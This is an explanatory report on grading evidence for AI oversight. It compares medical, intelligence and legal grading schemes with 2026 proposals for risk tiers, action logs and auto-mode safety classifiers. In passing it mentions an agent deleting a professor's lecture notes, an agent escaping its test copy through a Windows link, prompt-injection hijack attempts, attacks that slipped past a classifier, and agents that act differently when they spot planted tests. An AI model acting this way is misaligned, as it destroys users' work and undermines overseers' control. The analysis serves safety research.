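| 1 | Large-scale attacks, invented identities and misuse of leaked personal details | View and change some of their own details, but not commit fraud directly |
| 2 | Targeted attacks, and basic forgery or theft of documents | Change financial details, such as where a payment goes |
| 3 | Sophisticated forgery and deception | Administer servers or reach large amounts of sensitive data |

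The agency then considers the harm the checks themselves might do, such as invading privacy or making the service hard to use. It can adjust the level as a result, but it has to document and justify the decision.

NIST's scheme is easier to apply to permissions than GRADE because it starts with the harm and then sets the evidence required, whereas GRADE starts with the evidence. However, the evidence in NIST's scheme concerns only who the user is. Claude had legitimate access to the law professor's lecture notes when it deleted them, so a stricter login would not have prevented the deletion. NIST's guidelines also do not explicitly address software that logs in to other software or uses another service on a person's behalf, which is how many agents work.

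### What the 2026 proposals grade

Claude Code's auto mode already sorts actions into tiers. Several proposals from 2026 would do something similar for other kinds of work.

| Subject | What the proposal grades | What the grade decides |
|---|---|---|
| Code for regulated companies | The task's possible effects | Whether a person approves the plan, the release, both or neither |
| Stages of an agent's task | How checkable, risky and contested the stage is | Where people check the work and who signs it off |
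| Scientific claims | The evidence for the claim | How strongly researchers may word it |
| An agent's next action | The action's risk | How much checking must come first |
| Signed records of an action | Whether the records meet a stated policy | Whether a bank, for example, releases a payment |

The first, second and fourth mainly grade the task rather than the evidence. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar approach for whole AI systems, in which developers specify in advance the precautions that each level of expected harm requires. Such tiers estimate C in the threshold formula, but overseers still need to know whether the checks at each tier are accurate enough for that C.

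**Code for regulated companies.** *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three tiers for code that AI agents write for banks and other regulated companies. A change to the rules for approving loans belongs in Tier 1, where a person approves the agent's plan before it writes any code and the result before release. A change to the transfer screen of a banking app belongs in Tier 2, where a person approves only the release. A new field in an internal log belongs in Tier 3, where the code goes live automatically if it passes its tests.

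All three tiers require test results, security scans, a record of how the agent produced the code, and monitoring after release. Tiers 1 and 2, which are riskier, also require a named reviewer and a signed approval, but not better tests. Anthropic's testers showed that a person's approval can add little, although people may take more care when approving a plan, as in Tier 1.

Kang's rules also give some odd results when applied in the published order. Reversibility affects the tier only for code that supports customer systems indirectly, so a script that permanently deletes internal records could go live in Tier 3 without anyone's approval if it had no link to a regulated function. Internal code with a direct link to the loan-approval system goes to Tier 1, but similar code that customers use directly goes to Tier 2, because the rule about customers comes first. This contradicts Kang's theorem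 that higher risk never leads to less oversight.

Kang estimates that companies would keep about 91% of the speed of unsupervised agents. This figure comes from assumed speeds and an assumed mix of tasks, and Kang had no data from real use.

**Stages of a task.** *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades each stage of a task as high, medium or low on how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the work is, how disputed the goal is, and how much someone must answer for the result. The grades point to five tiers, and one task can need several. For a coding agent, software can check whether the code compiles, sampled tests can check how it behaves, and a long run needs checks along the way. If the goal is unsettled, a person with authority over it must decide, and a legally responsible person must sign off some releases.

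For long runs, the paper calculates how far apart the checks can be. If each step is right with probability p when the earlier ones were right, then L steps in a row are all right with probability p^L. To keep that probability at or above a target t, the most steps allowed between checks is

L = ln t / ln p, rounded down

With p at 95% and t at 50%, this gives 13 steps. A run of 100 steps then needs eight checks. If each check has a 99% chance of correcting work that has gone wrong, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%.

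That guarantee depends heavily on the assumed 99%. If the checks were only as good as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the upper limit would be about 99%, which is too high to be a useful guarantee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers must measure both rates in each deployment, and that the high, medium and low grades are matters of judgment.

**Scientific claims.** *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) contains a ladder that comes closer to grading evidence. The action it permits is making a claim.

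| Level | What researchers may claim | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI proposed a possible explanation | It is plausible and consistent with the literature |
| 1 | A model or simulation supports it | Computational tests with proper comparisons |
| 2 | It holds in this experimental system | A controlled experiment |
| 3 | Independent work supports it | Another laboratory or dataset |
| 4 | The causal mechanism holds up under intervention | Experiments that change the supposed cause |
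| 5 | It holds generally, within stated limits | Replication in several settings |
| 6 | It is ready for practical use | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in use |

One of the paper's examples is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory widely credited with discovering 43 new materials. After a correction, the evidence supported the narrower claim that A-Lab had made a set of target compounds, as judged by specified criteria. Showing that the compounds were new required identifying them correctly, searching databases and getting an independent review.

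The levels do not always come in this order. A single laboratory can show that changing a cause changes the effect (level 4) before anyone has replicated the work (level 3). The paper presents the ladder as a template for each field to adapt, and notes that mathematicians can accept a theorem based on a checked proof, without experiments. On this ladder, an AI developer with only its own controlled safety tests would be at level 2. It could say that its model behaved safely in those tests, but not that the model is safe in general.

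**Signed records.** The remaining two proposals are individual Internet-Drafts, documents that people submit for discussion to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Neither is an adopted standard, and drafts expire after six months unless updated.

*Action Evidence Graphs and Evidence Policy Replay for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-AEG)* (Schrock, 2026) describes a bank that must decide whether an agent's records justify releasing a payment. The example policy requires a named person's authorisation less than five minutes old, a permit less than ten minutes old that refers to that specific authorisation, and proof of the agent's identity less than an hour old. One set of records met the policy three minutes after the authorisation but was out of date an hour later.

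The bank sets the policy, so an agent's operator cannot choose how much evidence is enough. There are five possible verdicts: the records are sufficient, missing, out of date, in conflict or unverifiable. The verdict is "missing" if a required record is absent, and "unverifiable" if the operator claims a link between records that the records don't contain. The Admiralty Code similarly distinguishes a source with no record from one with a bad record.

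The draft uses "admissible" to mean sufficient, but Schrock notes that this use has no legal meaning and does not guarantee that the action was correct or safe. A valid signature can prove who approved a payment without showing that they read the request.

### Earning less oversight

Kang's scheme lets a type of task move down a tier after at least 20 deployments in a row without anomalies, if the rejection rate is below 5% and compliance staff agree. With only 20 reviews, a single rejection would prevent the move, since the rate would be exactly 5%.

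If each deployment independently fails with probability f, the chance of 20 clean ones is (1 − f)^20. The 95% upper bound on f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%

After 20 clean deployments, a failure rate of about one in seven is therefore still possible. Ruling out lower rates takes much longer.

| True failure rate | Chance of 20 clean deployments in a row | Clean deployments needed to rule out this rate at 95% confidence |
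|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The 14% figure is also optimistic for two reasons. A deployment counts as clean if nobody notices a problem, so if monitoring detects only half of all failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 28%. An agent can also keep trying until it has 20 clean deployments in a row. One that fails 10% of the time would get there after 72 deployments on average, and a rule that considers only the latest run would ignore the earlier failures.

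More importantly, the 20 deployments happen under human review. If reviewers quietly fix the agent's mistakes, a clean record shows that the agent works well with its reviewers, but not that it can work without them. The rejection rate helps only if reviewers are paying attention. Kang's records of how reviewers modified the code would be better evidence.

Twenty may still be enough for changes to an app's look, which staff can undo in minutes, but it would be far too few for code that decides who gets a loan.

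*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), the other Internet-Draft, also makes oversight easier to increase than to relax. Before an agent acts, the system sets the level of checking the action requires. The agent might act alone, prepare a draft for a person to confirm, or wait for a person's permission. One failed check immediately raises the requirement for that kind of action by one level, and the requirement falls by one level only after the share of passed checks has stayed high for a set period.

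This works only if the checks are accurate. If they wrongly fail 1% of good actions, even a flawless agent would face a stricter requirement about once every 100 actions. If they miss most bad actions, the agent would gain more autonomy than it should have.

The draft leaves the thresholds and the number of checks to each organisation. It is also unclear about what happens after one failure in 100 checks. One passage requires an immediate increase, but another requires an increase only if the pass rate falls below the lower threshold, and a 99% pass rate might not be below it.

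### What a log has to contain

All these schemes depend on records, but a complete, tamper-proof log can still lack the fact needed to settle a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a log can answer a yes-or-no legal question about particular events. The log must show which legal category the events belong to and record the relation between them that the answer depends on.

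Janssen's main example involves two agents in the same company. Agent A may read confidential information about a planned deal. Agent B may send messages to traders, who must not receive that information. The log shows that A read a file and that B later sent a message. The company allows both actions, but it needs to know whether information from the file reached the traders.

Suppose A passes the details to B on Monday, and B writes about public news instead on Tuesday. If the log records only the actions, its entries look the same on both days. No reviewer or program could get both answers right from the log alone.

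| What the log records | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Actions only | A read a file, and B sent a message |
| Actions and categories | A read confidential deal information, and B sent a message to traders |
| Actions and relations | B's message drew on the file that A read |
| Actions, categories and relations | B's message to traders drew on confidential deal information |

Only the last version answers the question. Li and colleagues similarly argue that if two runs leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal, a monitor needs information from outside the record to tell them apart. The models that judged job cancellations had the same problem because they had no information about who owned the jobs.

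Janssen's test would also expose a weak record of compliance with Article 14(5), such as one that lists only two names beside a match. The names don't show whether both people had the necessary training and authority (a category), or whether the second person checked the match separately from the first (a relation).

Passing the test is not enough, because someone may have mislabelled or omitted events. Tracing information can also fail when an agent summarises a file or a person copies something from one screen to another. Tracing is especially hard with language models, because anything an agent writes after reading a confidential file might draw on it. A system that labelled all such text as confidential would probably raise many false alarms.

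The test may also be too strict. Janssen counts a question as answered only if the log settles it, but courts often decide on probabilities. If B messages the traders within a minute of A's reading on most days, and rarely at other times, even a bare log is evidence of a leak. The log could justify pausing both agents, and together with other evidence it might be enough for a civil court.

Janssen plans to test the idea with three panels of experts, who will answer the same questions from different records. One panel will see only the actions, another will also see the relations, and the third will see the categories too. If the first panel does about as well as the third on questions that depend on relations, the criterion is wrong or trivial. Janssen had not yet recruited the panels when the report came out in July 2026.

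## What the schemes share and where they differ

Reviewers, intelligence officers, courts and AI developers all grade evidence before they act on it, but they grade different things and attach different consequences to the result.

| Scheme | What it grades | Who grades | How evidence combines | What a grade permits | Checked against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | Reviewers, before a panel decides | Start from study design, then move up or down for listed reasons | A strong or conditional recommendation, with exceptions | Yes; the top grade did best, and the lower ones were hard to tell apart |
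| Admiralty Code | A source and its report, separately | Intelligence officers | By judgment, with no rule for merging letter and number | Nothing by itself | Hardly; studies mostly tested how people use the grades |
| Standards of proof | All the evidence for a claim | Police, judges and jurors | By overall judgment | A particular act, such as an arrest | Hardly; surveys asked what the standards mean to people |
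| Auto mode | One proposed action | A model | One model weighs the command against the user's words | The action runs | Yes; the miss rate varied widely between tests |
| Risk reports | The danger from a model | Its developer, with some outside review | By judgment, from graded reasons | No fixed act, though it supports deployment | Partly; Anthropic tested its audits but not its overall ratings |

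Only the legal standards and auto mode closely tie a grade of evidence to the act it permits. Of the two, only auto mode has known error rates, and it has the narrowest scope of all the schemes.

The schemes also differ in who can overrule the grader. A judge can rule an arrest unlawful even if the police officer thought it justified, and a defence lawyer's job is to challenge the evidence. Anthropic grades its own models, and outside reviewers mostly see what it chooses to show them.

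### One deletion under three schemes

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder of old files that has no backup. The user has said only that the project is full of junk. An automated judge approves the deletion. In tests, this judge approved 90% of 900 safe deletions and 20% of 100 dangerous ones, but the users in those tests had always named the files. The project's log also shows that a colleague opened several of the files yesterday.

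A reviewer using GRADE would rate the evidence for the judge's accuracy. The rating would start at high because the tests compared the judge's verdicts with known answers. The reviewer would then lower it to moderate for indirectness, because the test requests were clearer than this one.

The judge missed 20 of only 100 dangerous cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, which gives a pass a likelihood ratio of roughly 3 to 7. If 90% of proposed deletions are safe, approving this one requires a ratio of 111. The whole range is below that, so imprecision is no reason to lower the rating. The reviewer can be moderately certain that a pass is not enough, and a panel could recommend against relying on the judge for any deletion without a backup. The colleague's visit does not affect the rating, which is about the judge in general.

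Under the Admiralty Code, an intelligence officer would grade the judge and this verdict separately. The judge's record on clear requests might earn it a B, but it has no record with vague ones like this, so it gets an F. Its verdict that the folder is safe to delete gets a 4, meaning doubtful, because somebody was using the folder yesterday. The combined grade, F4, is a warning to whoever has to decide.

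**Standards of proof.** A court would consider the approval, the user's remark and the log together, and ask whether they are enough to justify permanent destruction. If the agent bears the burden of proof, it almost certainly loses.

Without the colleague's visit, the law might be too lenient. The judge's pass would raise the probability that the deletion is safe to 97.6%, which is above the 90% that courtroom judges associate with proof beyond a reasonable doubt but below the 99.9% that these stakes require. Criminal courts have had less need for such a high standard because freeing a guilty person does serious harm, while keeping a folder of junk does almost none.

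The answers diverge most clearly when one fact changes at a time.

| Change | GRADE | Admiralty Code | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has opened the files for years | No change | The 4 improves | The case for deletion is stronger |
| The judge does equally well in new tests with vague requests | Moderate rises to high | F becomes B | The approval counts for more |
| Someone makes a backup | Same rating, opposite recommendation | No change | A lower standard is enough |

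The recommendation flips in the last row because a backup lowers the threshold to 95%. A pass then needs a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and the whole range from 3 to 7 is above that.

An overseer who used only GRADE would overlook the colleague, and one who used only the Admiralty Code would have no reason to treat a backed-up folder differently. An overall legal judgment can take account of both, but it could hide that nobody had tested the judge on vague requests.

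Li suggests stating each scientific claim the evidence supports beside the stronger claim it does not, which would also help here. The judge's approval supports the claim that "this resembles deletions that were safe in tests", but not that "the user wants these files gone". Seeing the second claim listed as unsupported would remind an overseer to ask whether the user wants the files deleted.

### Do tiers throw away too much?

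A common objection to categories is that they discard information a number would have kept. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) introduce this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with the example of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Before the invasion, US military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

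To measure the loss, they used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of its category and compared its accuracy before and after. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a higher score means lower accuracy.

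| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven, narrower near 0% and 100% | 0.7% | 6% |

The figures for the best forecasters are large partly because their errors were small at the start. A few questions also raise the averages; the median increases for this group were 142%, 55%, 10% and 2%.

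For AI oversight, the most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Both scales have seven categories, but the one with narrow categories at the ends loses much less. Decisions about risky commands usually depend on probabilities close to 100%. On the scale with equal-width categories, the top category runs from 86% to 100%, so a deletion that is 90% likely to be safe falls in the same category as one that is 99.99% likely to be safe. Only the second should go ahead without a backup. Tiers with boundaries at odds of 9, 99, 999 and 9,999 to 1 would separate them.

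A defender of tiers can reply that a precise number is worth keeping only if it is accurate. Untrained forecasters who worked alone lost just 0.5% of their accuracy when their estimates were rounded into seven equal categories, because those estimates contained less useful detail.

Asking people for numbers can also make their estimates worse. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, randomly assigned national security officials to answer 35 questions with either percentages or seven fixed terms such as "likely". The officials who used percentages had 14% worse Brier scores, mainly because they gave too many answers near 0% and 100%. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the gap, and the difference was not significant among officials who scored better than the median.

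In one experiment, the same researchers found that numbers made readers more cautious. They asked 199 officials about a plan to rescue hostages, telling some that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain site and others that there was a 65 percent chance. Average support for the raid fell from 5.33 out of 7 with the word to 4.52 with the number, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But across several scenarios shown to 208 other officials, the format made no significant difference to support. The scenarios were fictional and had no right answer, so the results can't show whether the extra caution was wise.

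LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, tested decisions that have a right answer. Each night, volunteers chose whether to spend $1,000 salting a town's roads or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, and others got a recommendation based on the 17% rule.

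| What people saw with the forecast | Average expected loss per night, compared with the best choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | $330 |
| A recommendation | $293 |
| A percentage | $223 |
| A frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this") | $205 |

Anyone who always followed the recommendation would have avoided that loss, yet the recommendation did not significantly improve on the forecast alone. The table covers people who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the less accurate ones first, the format made no significant difference. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) also reported that people who saw both a recommendation and a probability did no better than people who saw only the probability.

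A recommendation of this kind is a two-tier scheme with a permission attached, and it failed because people ignored it. Software that enforces a rule doesn't have that problem, so the results are a reason to show people the number behind a tier, but not to remove tiers from automatic checks.

Numbers are also easier to interpret as intended. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people and found that their interpretations matched an official scale better when they saw numbers, or words with numbers, than when they saw words alone.

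The evidence from mock juries is mixed. The Legal Watchdog (2018) reports a study that found no significant difference in conviction rates between three verbal standards of proof. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* reviews research in which stating the standards as probabilities helped, but in *Jurors' Use of Standards of Proof in Decisions about Punitive Damages*, mock jurors tended to ignore the standard whether they received it in words or in numbers.

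Combining several signals is harder with tiers, which are usually ranges, than with exact numbers. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* describes four experiments in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. They did better with exact numbers than with words, but ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" gave no advantage over words.

People also combine verbal and numerical probabilities differently. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2019), in *Combining probability forecasts*, found that people who hear "60%" from two advisers tend to settle near 60%, while people who hear "likely" twice tend to conclude "very likely". Either conclusion can be wrong. From even odds, two independent signals that each justify 60% together justify about 69%, because 1.5 × 1.5 gives odds of 2.25 to 1. If the second signal only repeats the first, the probability stays at 60%. An overseer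 who sees "probably safe" from both a judge and an agent may therefore count the same assurance twice.

Overall, the experiments favour keeping measured numbers and converting them into permissions only at the last step. They provide little support for asking people to invent a percentage for an untested signal.

### Should overseers tier only the stakes?

Most of the 2026 proposals grade the task, and one could argue that this is enough. Harm falls into natural groups, such as reversible and irreversible, and the threshold formula gives the evidence required for each group. A judge with measured error rates either meets that requirement or doesn't, so grading the judge as "moderate" or "B" adds nothing.

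This argument works even when a judge's error rates are uncertain. Suppose two judges each missed 10% of the dangerous commands in their tests, but one test had 1,000 such commands and the other had 20. The true miss rate could be as high as about 12% for the first judge and 30% for the second. An overseer can use these upper estimates instead of 10% and still doesn't need a tier.

The argument fails when the tests covered the wrong kind of case. Auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's sample but 70% of the unsafe actions it reviewed in the later test with ambiguous requests. The second figure is far outside the 95% interval around the first, which allowed for chance but not for a change in the kind of request. An overseer who used 17% in the formula for an ambiguous request would get a badly wrong answer, despite its apparent precision.

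Signals therefore need at least a label showing whether anyone has measured their error rates on the kind of task at hand, on a different kind, or not at all. This is much simpler than GRADE's list of reasons or the Admiralty Code's 36 combinations. It also seems easier to apply consistently than a rating like "fairly reliable", because it records what testers did instead of how much someone trusts the signal.

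Tiers based on stakes can also be wrong, as they would have been for the agent that followed a Windows link out of its test copy.

### Grades that go out of date

A tumour doesn't adapt to the scan used to detect it, so a good study of a scan can remain useful for years. Infections are a partial exception, since bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug. But informants can learn which stories please their handlers, and burglars who know about fingerprinting can wear gloves. Officers and courts deal with this partly by judging each report or case afresh, but they still rely on records and methods that people can learn to exploit.

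AI systems can adapt too, as judges' loss of reliability under training shows, and developers often replace them. In Anthropic's August 2026 post on auto mode, the results for OpenAI's Codex came from a version that OpenAI had updated the week before. In the same tests, all 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions failed, but the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks tailored to the newer models might do better, so the result is weaker evidence that those models resist hijacking than it appears.

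Software is much faster to retest than a medical treatment. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had got past auto mode and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the withheld attacks. The classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Since even an improvement can introduce new errors, a grade should expire whenever the judge changes, even for the better.

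A practical rule would be to record the judge's version, the agent's version and the kind of task beside each grade. If any of these changed, the signal would return to F until someone retested it.

Regular spot checks could catch unannounced changes. Suppose a judge's miss rate has been 10%, and overseers plant 100 dangerous commands each month in places where they can do no damage. If overseers investigate whenever the judge misses 16 or more, they have about an 87% chance each month of catching a rise in the miss rate to 20%, and only about a 4% chance of investigating when nothing has changed. However, planted commands reveal only the kinds of failure that overseers thought to include, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises one.

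### When weak evidence is enough to stop an action

If the only choices are to allow an action or block it for good, permitting and stopping share one threshold. A deletion that needs a 99.9% chance of being safe should be blocked if there is more than a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous. A pause is different because it leaves both choices open. If a check always reveals the danger, pausing for one is worthwhile when

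probability of danger > cost of the check / harm prevented

Suppose 1 deletion in 1,000 is dangerous, and a probe raises an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10. The chance of danger is then about 1%, which is far too low to conclude that the agent is misbehaving. But a check takes two minutes, so if a wrong deletion would waste 999 minutes, checking is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 0.2%, and the alarm justifies a pause. If a backup would cut the loss to 19 minutes, the threshold rises to about 11%, and the agent should carry on.

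The quality of the check matters as much as the burden it imposes. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold for requesting a review of the deletion without a backup rises from 0.2% to 1.5%, and the probe's alarm no longer justifies interrupting that reviewer. Blocking the deletion automatically or making a backup would be better.

How disruptive a false alarm is depends on the response it triggers. Anthropic says that in auto mode, the agent usually just has to retry once. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked commands has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be intolerable if every alarm ended the session, but it is a minor nuisance if the agent can continue. Auto mode can also respond with a warning, which is milder than blocking. When a second agent returns from a delegated task and the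 classifier flags one of its actions, the first agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

False alarms do more harm when they go to people, who may stop listening. In LeClerc's first experiment, the system recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with more accurate forecasts, and the temperature reached freezing on only 17 of those 42. The recommendations were still correct, since salt was cheap compared with the penalty. But people followed them for only three nights on average before giving up.

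In a second experiment with 354 people, LeClerc tested whether fewer alarms would help. The penalty was $5,000, so the best rule was to salt at a 20% chance of freezing. Groups got recommendations based on different cutoffs, and half the people also saw the probability.

| Cutoff for recommending salt | Nights with a recommendation, out of 60 | Of those, nights without a freeze | Average expected cost per night, recommendation only | Average expected cost per night, with probability |
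|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | $1,042 | $997 |

People who saw only the temperature forecast had an average cost of $1,084, and the best possible was $920. Raising the cutoff from 20% to 30% made little difference, while adding the probability saved about $40 to $60 at every cutoff. This suggests that an overseer who gets too many false alarms would gain more from seeing how likely each alarm is to be true than from getting slightly fewer false ones. Real warnings may also hold up better after false alarms than these did. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily for a hurricane said they would evacuate again.

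Stopping an agent is not always safe, though. An agent that stops halfway through converting a company's database may leave it unusable, and one that stops while containing a cyberattack may let the attacker back in. In these cases, overseers should do most of the checking before the work starts and give the agent a safe point to return to if an alarm comes later.
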